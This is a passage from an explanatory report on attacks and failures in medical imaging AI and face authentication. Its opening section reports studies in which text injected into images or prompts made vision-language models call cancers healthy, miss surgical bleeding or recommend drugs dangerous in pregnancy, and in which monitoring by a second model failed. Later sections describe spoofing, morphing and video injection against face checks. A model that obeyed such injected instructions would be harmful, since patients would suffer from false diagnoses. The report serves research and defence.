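Vision-language models, which answer in words, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that the model treats as an instruction rather than as data to examine. The text can be in the typed question, the image or another file that the model reads. The attacker needs only a way to insert a sentence, without gradients or a copy of the model, so prompt injection is much closer than adversarial noise to the simple attacks that critics of the field expect.

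Clusmann and colleagues tested hidden instructions on images from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers: three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photos. They asked four models to describe each image and inserted an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the question, in the image or in a different image shown just before. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more cancers than without the instruction.

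| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

A model that misses at least one obvious cancer in six, as in the left-hand column, is not fit to diagnose patients even without an attacker. Some injections used very small or low-contrast text, which the paper describes as not obvious to human observers. This made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. For Claude 3 Opus, low contrast reduced the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%, presumably because the model often couldn't read the text.

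Simple safeguards mostly failed. The team told the models to behave ethically and, separately, had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction reduced the success rate of injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, explain why checking one part of a system against another can fail. Their experimental skin cancer system has two parts: a search tool that finds similar past cases and takes a majority vote, and a vision-language model that reasons about the image. Both receive the same photo, altered to include hidden text. When the only options are "cancer" and "not cancer", two wrong answers must match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Both parts were wrong in 55% of cases when the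 system cropped the photo to the lesion before searching, and in 35% when it searched with the whole photo. Cropping first kept the hidden text large enough for the search tool to read.

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) at the Kyushu Institute of Technology tested newer models, including MedGemma, which was trained for medical use. They again used 18 cancer cases from the same six types of image, and compared prompt injection with adversarial noise prepared using other models.

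| Model | Prompt injection succeeded | Transferred noise succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Noise designed with full access to MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time. The models rank differently in the two columns, so a hospital can't infer a model's resistance to one attack from its resistance to the other. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant to injection. But their suggestion is based on one medical model and 18 patients, and MedGemma's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet is only ten points.

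*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which four models performed tasks such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge in 100 clips of surgical video. When a false message appeared throughout the clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. A brief message at the start reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only to 71%. False alarms were as easy to cause as misses. On clips without bleeding, a message claiming that there was some reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text didn't match the video.

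Medical advice given purely in text is also vulnerable to prompt injection. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations with patients, and injections succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Some led the model to recommend drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, such as thalidomide.

Several of these studies appeared in 2026, but the commercial models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows that misleading inputs can change diagnoses across six types of medical image, but it also uses 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates may be quite different for models released in 2026. Newer models weren't consistently safer in the earlier tests, though differences in method make the two sets of figures hard to compare.

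### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The later experiments described above used only research networks, simulations or general-purpose models, and none of these works documents a malicious attack on a diagnostic network in clinical use. As with stickers on road signs, such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because networks also make mistakes for innocent reasons, such as a change of scanner.

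Finlayson and colleagues were unsure how soon to act, because strict rules written too early might guard against the wrong attacks, and keeping useful software out of clinics until it is fully robust could do more harm than good. They recommend a simpler step, having the device compute a hash of each image when it captures it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, so an investigator can later check whether the network received the original file. This would expose swapped scans, generated tumours, added text and adversarial noise, but not a patch on the lens or a dermatologist tilting the camera to an angle that happens to change the network's answer, because both act before the device records the image.

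## Diagnostic models that rely on hospital-specific cues

A diagnostic network can misread an unaltered scan because of what it learned in training. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most training X-rays with a certain style of corner marker come from a hospital where pneumonia is common, a network can score well by detecting the marker. Its accuracy then drops at a hospital that uses other markers.

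Shortcuts cause errors on ordinary images, often through a plainly visible cue, whereas an adversarial example requires someone to change the image to cause an error. Shortcuts also differ from a simple lack of data. A network trained on too few scans does badly on new scans from its own hospital, and more scans of the same kind will help. If the network has learned a shortcut, it does well on those new scans, and training on more of them only reinforces the shortcut.

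### How a scanner can stand in for a diagnosis

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Suppose hospital A takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them with a portable machine. Pneumonia is present in 120 of the portable images and 40 of the others. Hospital B has the same number of portable images and the same number of cases, but it uses the portable machine on sick and healthy patients alike, so 16% of each group has pneumonia. A network that ignores the lungs and labels every portable image "pneumonia" would get these results:

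| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia found (of 160) | 120 | 32 |
| False alarms (of 840) | 80 | 168 |
| Correct answers | 88% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At hospital B the network is useless. It is right 70% of the time, but software that never raised an alarm would be right 84% of the time there.

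A real network would combine the scanner cue with some signs of disease in the lungs, so its accuracy would usually fall less sharply.

### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and melanoma

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The team trained a neural network on a combined set of NIH and Mount Sinai images, then tested it on new images.

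| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test because it could raise its score by telling apart the two hospitals that supplied its training images. Ranking patients purely by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the same test. Within either hospital, the network did no better than the 0.815 it scored at a new hospital, so the drop from 0.931 need not reflect a failure to cope with a new hospital.

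A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

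Another experiment provides the strongest evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are each uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

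Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

Early COVID-19 detectors had even worse training data. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The detector performed well on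 new images from these collections but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

To find the cues responsible, they then mapped the pixels that most affected the score. The maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive patient. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's score more, and none lowered the positive image's score as much.

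DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better in Valencia. Counting X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease didn't help either, which rules out that the Spanish cases were just harder to see. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, DeGrave thought clinical use of these detectors was "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, possibly only for research.

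The third early case concerns a neural network approved for sale in Europe. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without such ink. Without ink, the network raised 17 false alarms and missed one melanoma. With ink, it found every melanoma but raised 58 false alarms. Because the moles were the same in both sets, the ink must have caused the difference. A plausible explanation is that melanomas in the training photos had carried ink more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

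### Tests of newer models

Vision-language models learn from scans paired with written reports, which may also contain hospital-specific habits. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tested such models and the image networks inside them on four public collections of chest X-rays. An image network trained on NIH labels reached an AUC of 0.85 on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, when it was first trained on everyday photos, and 0.88 when it was first trained on unlabelled chest X-rays. The researchers do not claim that this difference is statistically significant, because they no longer have the results of individual runs.

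Their models did far worse at matching X-rays to reports. A model trained on Spanish data had to pick the right report for an American X-ray from 6,800 entries. The right one was among its top ten choices in 0.20% to 0.22% of cases, compared with 0.15% for guessing. On the Spanish collection, with 15,000 entries, it was in the top ten in about 0.25% of cases, nearly four times the rate for guessing. The models were therefore poor at this task even on Spanish data, and barely better than chance on American data. The scoring was harsh, since an identical report filed under another entry counted as a mistake. Another table in the paper gives 1.3% for the top ten among 6,800 entries, which conflicts with the 0.20% to 0.22% reported here.

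Bouaziz and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could still predict from a model's internal representations which part of the dataset an image came from. They had only folder names, not confirmed hospitals, to identify each part, so this is weaker evidence than the 2018 result. The method that removed most of this information also reduced the model's performance the most.

Hospitals also process images after taking them, and each step can change the picture. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of change: uneven shading like that a scanner might produce, altered contrast and display settings, and the resizing and compression that happen when staff export a file. For each image, they searched for the settings that did the most harm while keeping the picture similar to the original. The table shows results for Rad-CLIP, a radiology model, on 100 chest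 X-rays with disease and 100 without.

| Changes allowed | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.5% |
| Shading only | 68.0% |
| Resizing and compression only | 52.0% |
| Contrast and display only | 40.0% |
| Any of these, alone or combined | 28.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 28% reflects the search for the worst case and is little evidence of how the model would usually perform at a new hospital. The test is closer to an attack that uses realistic changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that chained changes do more harm than single ones, but the full search had an advantage because it could also choose a single change whenever that lowered accuracy most. On abdominal CT, the four models they tested were only 50% to 57.5% accurate before any change, so a drop from there means little.

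### Devices already in hospitals

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies tell hospitals to expect a fixed model's performance to decline as equipment, software and patients change. To document such a decline, someone would have to measure a cleared device's accuracy at installation and again later. Several recent studies come close to doing this.

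In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting the results affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the software needed a new threshold for flagging possible cancers. The team found this problem during a trial installation, so it isn't an example of software getting worse in routine use.

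A commercial AI product can also perform differently on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme. Machines are routinely replaced and updated, and a clinic that switched between these types might see the product's performance change from one week to the next. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that image-processing software, settings and radiation dose varied. The audit did not measure whether this variation affected the results of any AI product.

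Performance can differ between groups of patients even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second group from the same institution that extended to January 2022. The classifier was a research model, not a cleared device.

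Clear cases may be hard to find partly because few people are looking. According to *Navigating uncharted waters*, the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 medical device companies in 2023 and 2024 and found inadequate monitoring at all of them, and nearly half had no monitoring plan. RAPS (2025) reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices when US regulators cleared them. A hospital that suspected a decline in the performance of one of the other 398 would have no such study to compare its results with.

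### What the remedies can do

Adding hospitals to the training data helps only if the disease rate doesn't vary by hospital. In the 2018 experiments, the performance gap between the training hospitals and new ones disappeared when both training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. Pooling the data without balancing those rates gave a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than training on the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, but Indiana had only 39 cases, so the difference could be chance. Drawing all the data from one region doesn't solve the problem either. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the Valencia region, it also did much worse on the other collection. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they recommend that every hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

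Developers can sometimes remove a cue if they know what it is. When Winkler and colleagues cropped the photos to the mole, false alarms fell from 58 to 3 and the network still detected every melanoma. Cropping would be much less effective at removing a scanner's signature, which is present in most parts of an X-ray.

Testing at an outside hospital, known as external validation, exposes cues that differ between hospitals but can miss cues that hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and pass tests at many hospitals, but miss patients in the emergency department who have no tube because nobody has diagnosed them yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so a detector might use sex as a cue and still pass external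 validation. They want developers to also examine which parts of the image drive the answer. Janizek warned that a few X-rays can look fine, and that problems become clear only over many images.

Local recalibration means choosing a new alarm threshold from a hospital's own data. It works if a new scanner raises or lowers everyone's score by a similar amount. The ink on the moles had roughly this effect. It more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still gave most melanomas higher scores than most harmless moles. A clinic that marked every mole could avoid many false alarms by raising the threshold. At the invented hospital B, where the AUC is 0.50, no threshold would help. Recalibration also needs enough local cases. Blum and colleagues compared a shared threshold with a separate one for each machine, but their data had only 130 cancers,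 an average of 43 per machine.

Monitoring has a better record of catching broken connections than of catching wrong diagnoses. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built, most of which outline organs or process images. Weekly counts showed that two had stopped receiving scans, one because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the other because of a change to the computer systems. An alert also prompts staff to check the results when images arrive from a new model of scanner, but it does not show whether accuracy has changed.

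A hospital can't measure a model's accuracy until it knows the true diagnoses, which may take months to emerge. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that current monitoring is often manual and reactive, and relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, from the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends checks that hospitals can carry out themselves and includes an appendix on updates to scanners and AI software.

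Detecting a drop in accuracy becomes harder if software reports normal X-rays on its own, because there is no radiologist's reading to compare with the software's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software has cleared. The sample would have to be large. If the software misses disease in 1 of every 1,000 images it clears, and a new scanner doubles that rate, a hospital that rechecks 500 cleared images a month would go from finding an average of one miss every two months to finding one a month. It could take a year or more to be confident that the miss rate had risen.

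## Impostors and altered faces in face authentication

The attacks on road signs and scans were experiments, with no confirmed malicious use. Impostors do attack face checks, because passing one can give them access to a bank account or a benefit payment, and they can often try from home with nobody watching. NIST's limit on false matches doesn't cover deliberate impersonation. The table lists four methods of impersonation.

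| Route | What the attacker needs | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation attack | A photo, screen or mask that shows the victim | Software that looks for signs of a fake, often called liveness detection |
| Adversarial accessory or image | A pattern or picture computed against the network, or against a similar one | A strict match threshold, and a service that doesn't reveal its scores |
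| Injection | Fake video, and a device whose camera feed the attacker controls | Checks that the video came from a real camera |
| Morphing | An accomplice, and an office that accepts applicants' own photos | Photos taken under supervision |

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) defines presentation attacks broadly enough to include both a photo of the victim and a patterned pair of glasses. The photo works because it resembles the victim, whereas the glasses exploit the network, and their wearer may look nothing like the victim to a person.

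### Patterned glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed that printed eyeglass frames could make a face recognition network misidentify the wearer as someone else. They tested two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143, and had full access to the weights of both. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. Each pair of frames cost about 22 cents to print.

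| Wearer and target | People the network knew | Photos labelled as the target | Photos accepted with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First man as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Woman as a male colleague | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Second man as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| First man as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
| Second man as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

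The last column counts only photos that the network assigned to the target with a probability above 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the network. That threshold blocked two of the six impersonations completely, but it also rejected about 8% of genuine photos. Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonating a chosen person, and succeeded in 80% to 100% of photos.

Both networks picked the most likely name from a fixed list. A phone instead compares the face with one stored record, so these rates don't carry over directly to phone logins. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its weights. All four impersonations they tried succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, the researchers had set up the service to recognise only ten people, and they added the glasses to the photos digitally instead of wearing them. In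 *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later reported glasses that were more robust and less conspicuous.

### A generated photo that matches the attacker

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated a photo of a nonexistent person who looks unlike the attacker but whom the network matches to the attacker's real face.

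The method relies on the geometry of embeddings. A typical network scales each embedding to length one, so every face is a point on a sphere in, say, 512 dimensions. Kim and colleagues argue that the points for faces with a shared trait, such as looking male, include a lower-dimensional sphere within this one. If that sphere has k dimensions and the full embedding has d, the closest point on it to an arbitrary face has a similarity to that face of roughly √(k/d), which is 0.44 for k = 100 and d = 512. Many research systems accept any pair that scores above about 0.34, so for most women there should be a male-looking face that such a system treats as the same person.

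The team tested this on Amazon's face comparison service, which declares a match at 80% confidence by default. Amazon recommends 99% for police work. The team counted an attack as successful if the service matched the generated photo to the target and the photo showed the chosen trait.

| Test | Success at 80% | Success at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two general collections of faces, using the service's scores | 67% to 94% | 0% to 14% |
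| Celebrity portraits, using the service's scores | 92% to 99% | 9% to 41% |
| Celebrity portraits, without querying the service | 22% to 63% | 1% to 7% |

The ranges cover different traits and image generators. The attack needs scores for only 100 comparisons per target, after a one-time preparation in which the attacker has the service compare 100 reference faces with one another (4,950 pairs). Skipping this preparation reduced the best result at the strict threshold from 13.7% to 0.4%.

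Kim and colleagues also tested their attack on complete commercial products, the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They uploaded profile photos generated from their own selfies and received verification badges after passing the live face check. Liveness detection doesn't stop it, because the face in front of the camera is real. A romance scammer could use the method to get a badge for a false identity. The method wouldn't give access to an existing customer's bank account, because an attacker would first have to replace the photo the bank holds.

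The simplest defence is to return only "accept" or "reject". Kim and colleagues worry that this could conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, although a service could presumably explain a rejection without revealing a precise score. Raising the similarity threshold, τ, also helps. By their formula, the attacker needs at least d × τ² reference faces, so raising τ from 0.34 to 0.5 increases the minimum from about 60 to 128. On an existing network, however, this also rejects more genuine users. A prototype that the team trained from scratch for a higher threshold reduced the attack's success by more than 80%.

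### How well software detects photos, screens and masks

Liveness detection has two error rates. The attack acceptance rate (APCER in test reports) is the share of attacks it classifies as genuine faces, and the genuine rejection rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it classifies as attacks. Both are separate from the false match and false non-match rates, which measure errors in the face comparison. A user has to pass both checks, so if one rejects 5% of genuine users and the other rejects 2%, and their errors are independent, 6.9% of genuine users fail.

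Here too, setting the threshold to accept fewer attacks means rejecting more genuine users. Ngan and colleagues suggest that a border gate, where fraud is rare and queues are long, might limit the rejection of genuine users, while a bank might limit the attacks it accepts. They tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The table gives the best result for each kind of impersonation.

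| Attack, in a single still image | Attacks accepted when 1% of genuine users are rejected | Genuine users rejected when 1% of attacks are accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. No single product achieved all of these results, because different algorithms were best at different attacks, and an attacker can choose the attack that a given product handles worst. The zero acceptance rate for silicone masks is based on only 207 test images, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%.

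Detection became harder for every algorithm when the picture was zoomed in enough to cut out the attacker's hands and the edges of the photo or tablet. The algorithms had apparently relied partly on those cues, much as the pneumonia network relied on the metal token at the edge of an X-ray. In every impersonation category, adding the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm.

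The NIST test covered only passive software, which analyses an image without asking the user to do anything. It excluded depth sensors, infrared light and active checks, which ask the user to blink or turn their head. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested both passive and active commercial products, with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. The trade publication Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two of the six active products and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack. The median error rate for attacks using screens and printed photos was 2%, but one product missed 88% of these attacks.

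Genuine users often failed active checks. The median active product accepted them 85% of the time and the worst only 41%. People over 45 failed about twice as often as younger adults. The median passive product made no errors on genuine users.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers the department's later round, which tested six active and 12 passive products. Eight of the passive products met the limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one, from Paravision, met the limit on accepting attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Another active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

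A vendor can describe such results selectively. Aware announced that its passive product blocked every attack in one of the test's three classes, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive product to meet the overall limit, so Aware's must have let through too many attacks in the other classes.

Even a low acceptance rate can be too high if the attacker has unlimited attempts. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would get past the liveness check about 5% of the time within three attempts and about 16% of the time within ten. Repeated attempts with the same mask aren't really independent, but a limit on retries still helps.

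### Video fed in behind the camera

In an injection attack, the system receives a digital image or video that never passed through the camera. A detector that looks for the edge of a tablet or the texture of paper misses the attack because neither is present. Ngan and colleagues say injection is a particular concern on personal devices, where software may be unable to distinguish a virtual camera from the physical one. Their test did not include injection, so the 0% result for photos and screens does not show that a system is protected against injected video.

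The bank therefore has to check the device and the source of the video as well as the face. Researchers also train detectors on physical and digital fakes together. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,875 people that covers 14 types of physical attack and 40 types of digital attack. A detector trained on this dataset may still miss fakes from a newer generator.

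In 2021, Chinese state media described a case that Shanghai prosecutors had brought against two people who turned purchased photos into videos of moving faces. The pair used a phone with a hijacked camera to feed the videos to the tax authority's face check, and issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

In 2023 Hong Kong police announced six arrests over the use of eight lost or stolen identity cards in 90 loan applications and 54 attempts to register bank accounts. Police said the group had used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered images and videos, at least 20 times to get past face recognition. Some of these may have been presentation attacks, since a deepfake can be played to the camera on a screen. The US Treasury's financial crime unit warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents.

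These cases show that the threat is real but not how common it is, because banks can report only the fakes they notice. Even when a bank catches a false face before opening an account, it may never learn who was behind it.

### One photo for two people

A morph is a photo that blends two people's faces. If a passport office accepts it, both people can travel on the same genuine passport. Ngan and Grother (2025) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that morphing software is widely available and takes little expertise to use. A morph is most convincing when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race, since a border officer may then see nothing wrong.

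Accurate face recognition doesn't stop morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces, and embeddings help explain why. If the embeddings of two faces have a cosine similarity of s, the point halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + s)/2) to each. For two people with a similarity of 0, this gives 0.71, about twice the threshold of 0.34 that many research systems use. A real morph won't fall exactly halfway, but it can be well off the midpoint and still match both people. A network that separates strangers more cleanly barely changes this result, and a threshold above 0.71 would probably reject many genuine travellers with old passport photos.

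NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures the share of morphs that match both of the people blended in them, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST reported in 2026 that leading developers had greatly reduced their algorithms' ordinary errors over seven years, but that the algorithms' vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all.

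Software can look for morphs in two ways. Single-image detectors search the submitted photo for traces of blending, such as odd patterns around the iris or nostrils. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on morphs made with software they were trained on, but often very poorly on other morphs. Printing and scanning the photo can also remove some traces. Differential detectors compare the suspect photo with a trusted one, such as a picture taken live at a border gate, and their accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods.

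Biometric Update reports that one of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. Nobody knows what proportion of photos are morphs, but if it were one in 10,000, that detector would raise about 139 false alarms for every morph it caught. Ngan suggests running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that false alarms don't delay travellers.

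Ngan and Grother note that ordinary border and immigration checks uncovered the cases known so far. They consider trusted photo capture much stronger protection than detection, because an official who takes the picture knows that it shows one person. A passport office that has a trusted live photo to give a differential detector could print that photo in the passport instead.

### When the system rejects the right person

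Most people who fail a face check are genuine users. In the first Homeland Security tests, 16 products compared selfies with identity documents, and nine of them wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update reports that 55% of the errors occurred when the software tried to extract the face from the document, and that the worst product matched nobody. In the later round, ten of 16 products met every minimum requirement, and some of the others had trouble cropping the face from the document before the comparison, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median active liveness check, which looks for fakes, rejected 15% of genuine users in the first tests, so a genuine user could be more likely to fail this check than the face comparison.

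Masks hide much of what the network uses to recognize a face. In July 2020 NIST tested 89 algorithms, all written before the pandemic, on photos with digitally added masks. The most accurate ones failed to match about 5% of people with masks, compared with about 0.3% without. Many otherwise good algorithms failed on 20% to 50%. Some later algorithms, which developers had adapted to masks, did much better. A mask can also set off the liveness check. In its 2023 test, NIST counted protective masks as a way to avoid recognition, and the best software flagged all of them, so a system configured to look for concealment could reject someone who wears a mask for health reasons.

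Poor light reduces the detail in the image and can push the owner's similarity score below the threshold. Some phones avoid much of the problem by projecting their own infrared light. The camera also affects accuracy. In the first Homeland Security tests, error rates varied significantly between smartphone models.

Ageing alters a face slowly, but a passport photo can be ten years old when its owner last uses it, and match scores tend to fall as the photo gets older. A phone can update its stored record of a face after successful logins, which is impossible with a printed passport photo.

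A system may mistake one twin for the other without anyone trying to deceive it. NIST's 2022 test of twins found that algorithms generally couldn't tell identical twins apart. Unrelated impostors also succeed more often if they resemble their target. In the first Homeland Security tests, impostors of the same demographic group as their target succeeded ten times as often as randomly chosen ones, which would raise a nominal rate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Ngan hopes that work on twins will also help with morphs, because both problems require a network to distinguish very similar faces.

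### Whether adversarial patterns add to the threat

Gilmer and colleagues' question about stop signs, whether an attacker would choose a computed pattern if something simpler worked, also applies to face authentication. An attacker trying to log in as an existing customer would usually choose the simpler method. A picture from social media would probably fool the product that missed 88% of screens and printed photos. Against a better product, the attacker could try a different mask or inject a video. The glasses of 2016 required the network's weights, and even then two of the six impersonations worked in only about one photo in six.

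An attacker opening an account in someone else's name may pass the face check with a forged licence that carries the victim's name and the attacker's photo, because the attacker's live face matches the picture. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man obtained unemployment benefits in other people's names by sending the identity company ID.me fake driving licences that showed him in wigs. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of seven products that check whether an identity document is genuine, several performed very badly and only one met the target for rejecting fakes.

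Adversarial patterns have a clearer advantage where people are watching. A guard at a staffed entrance would stop someone holding up a tablet, but might not be suspicious of a pair of glasses. Sharif and colleagues originally made this argument, although they didn't test whether observers noticed the glasses. An attacker who injects video could also add faint noise to a deepfake so that detection software misses it. This would avoid the difficulties of printing and lighting, but require knowledge of the detector or many attempts.

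The dating app experiment is the best evidence that adversarial images matter in practice. The attack worked on deployed products without access to their weights, and it produced a photo that appeared to show a stranger but still matched the attacker. A printed photo or a mask can't do this. Like morphing, the attack depends on the service accepting a reference photo of unknown origin. A dating app could block it by using a frame from the live check as the profile photo, and a passport office could block it by taking the picture itself.

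## Unequal error rates across demographic groups

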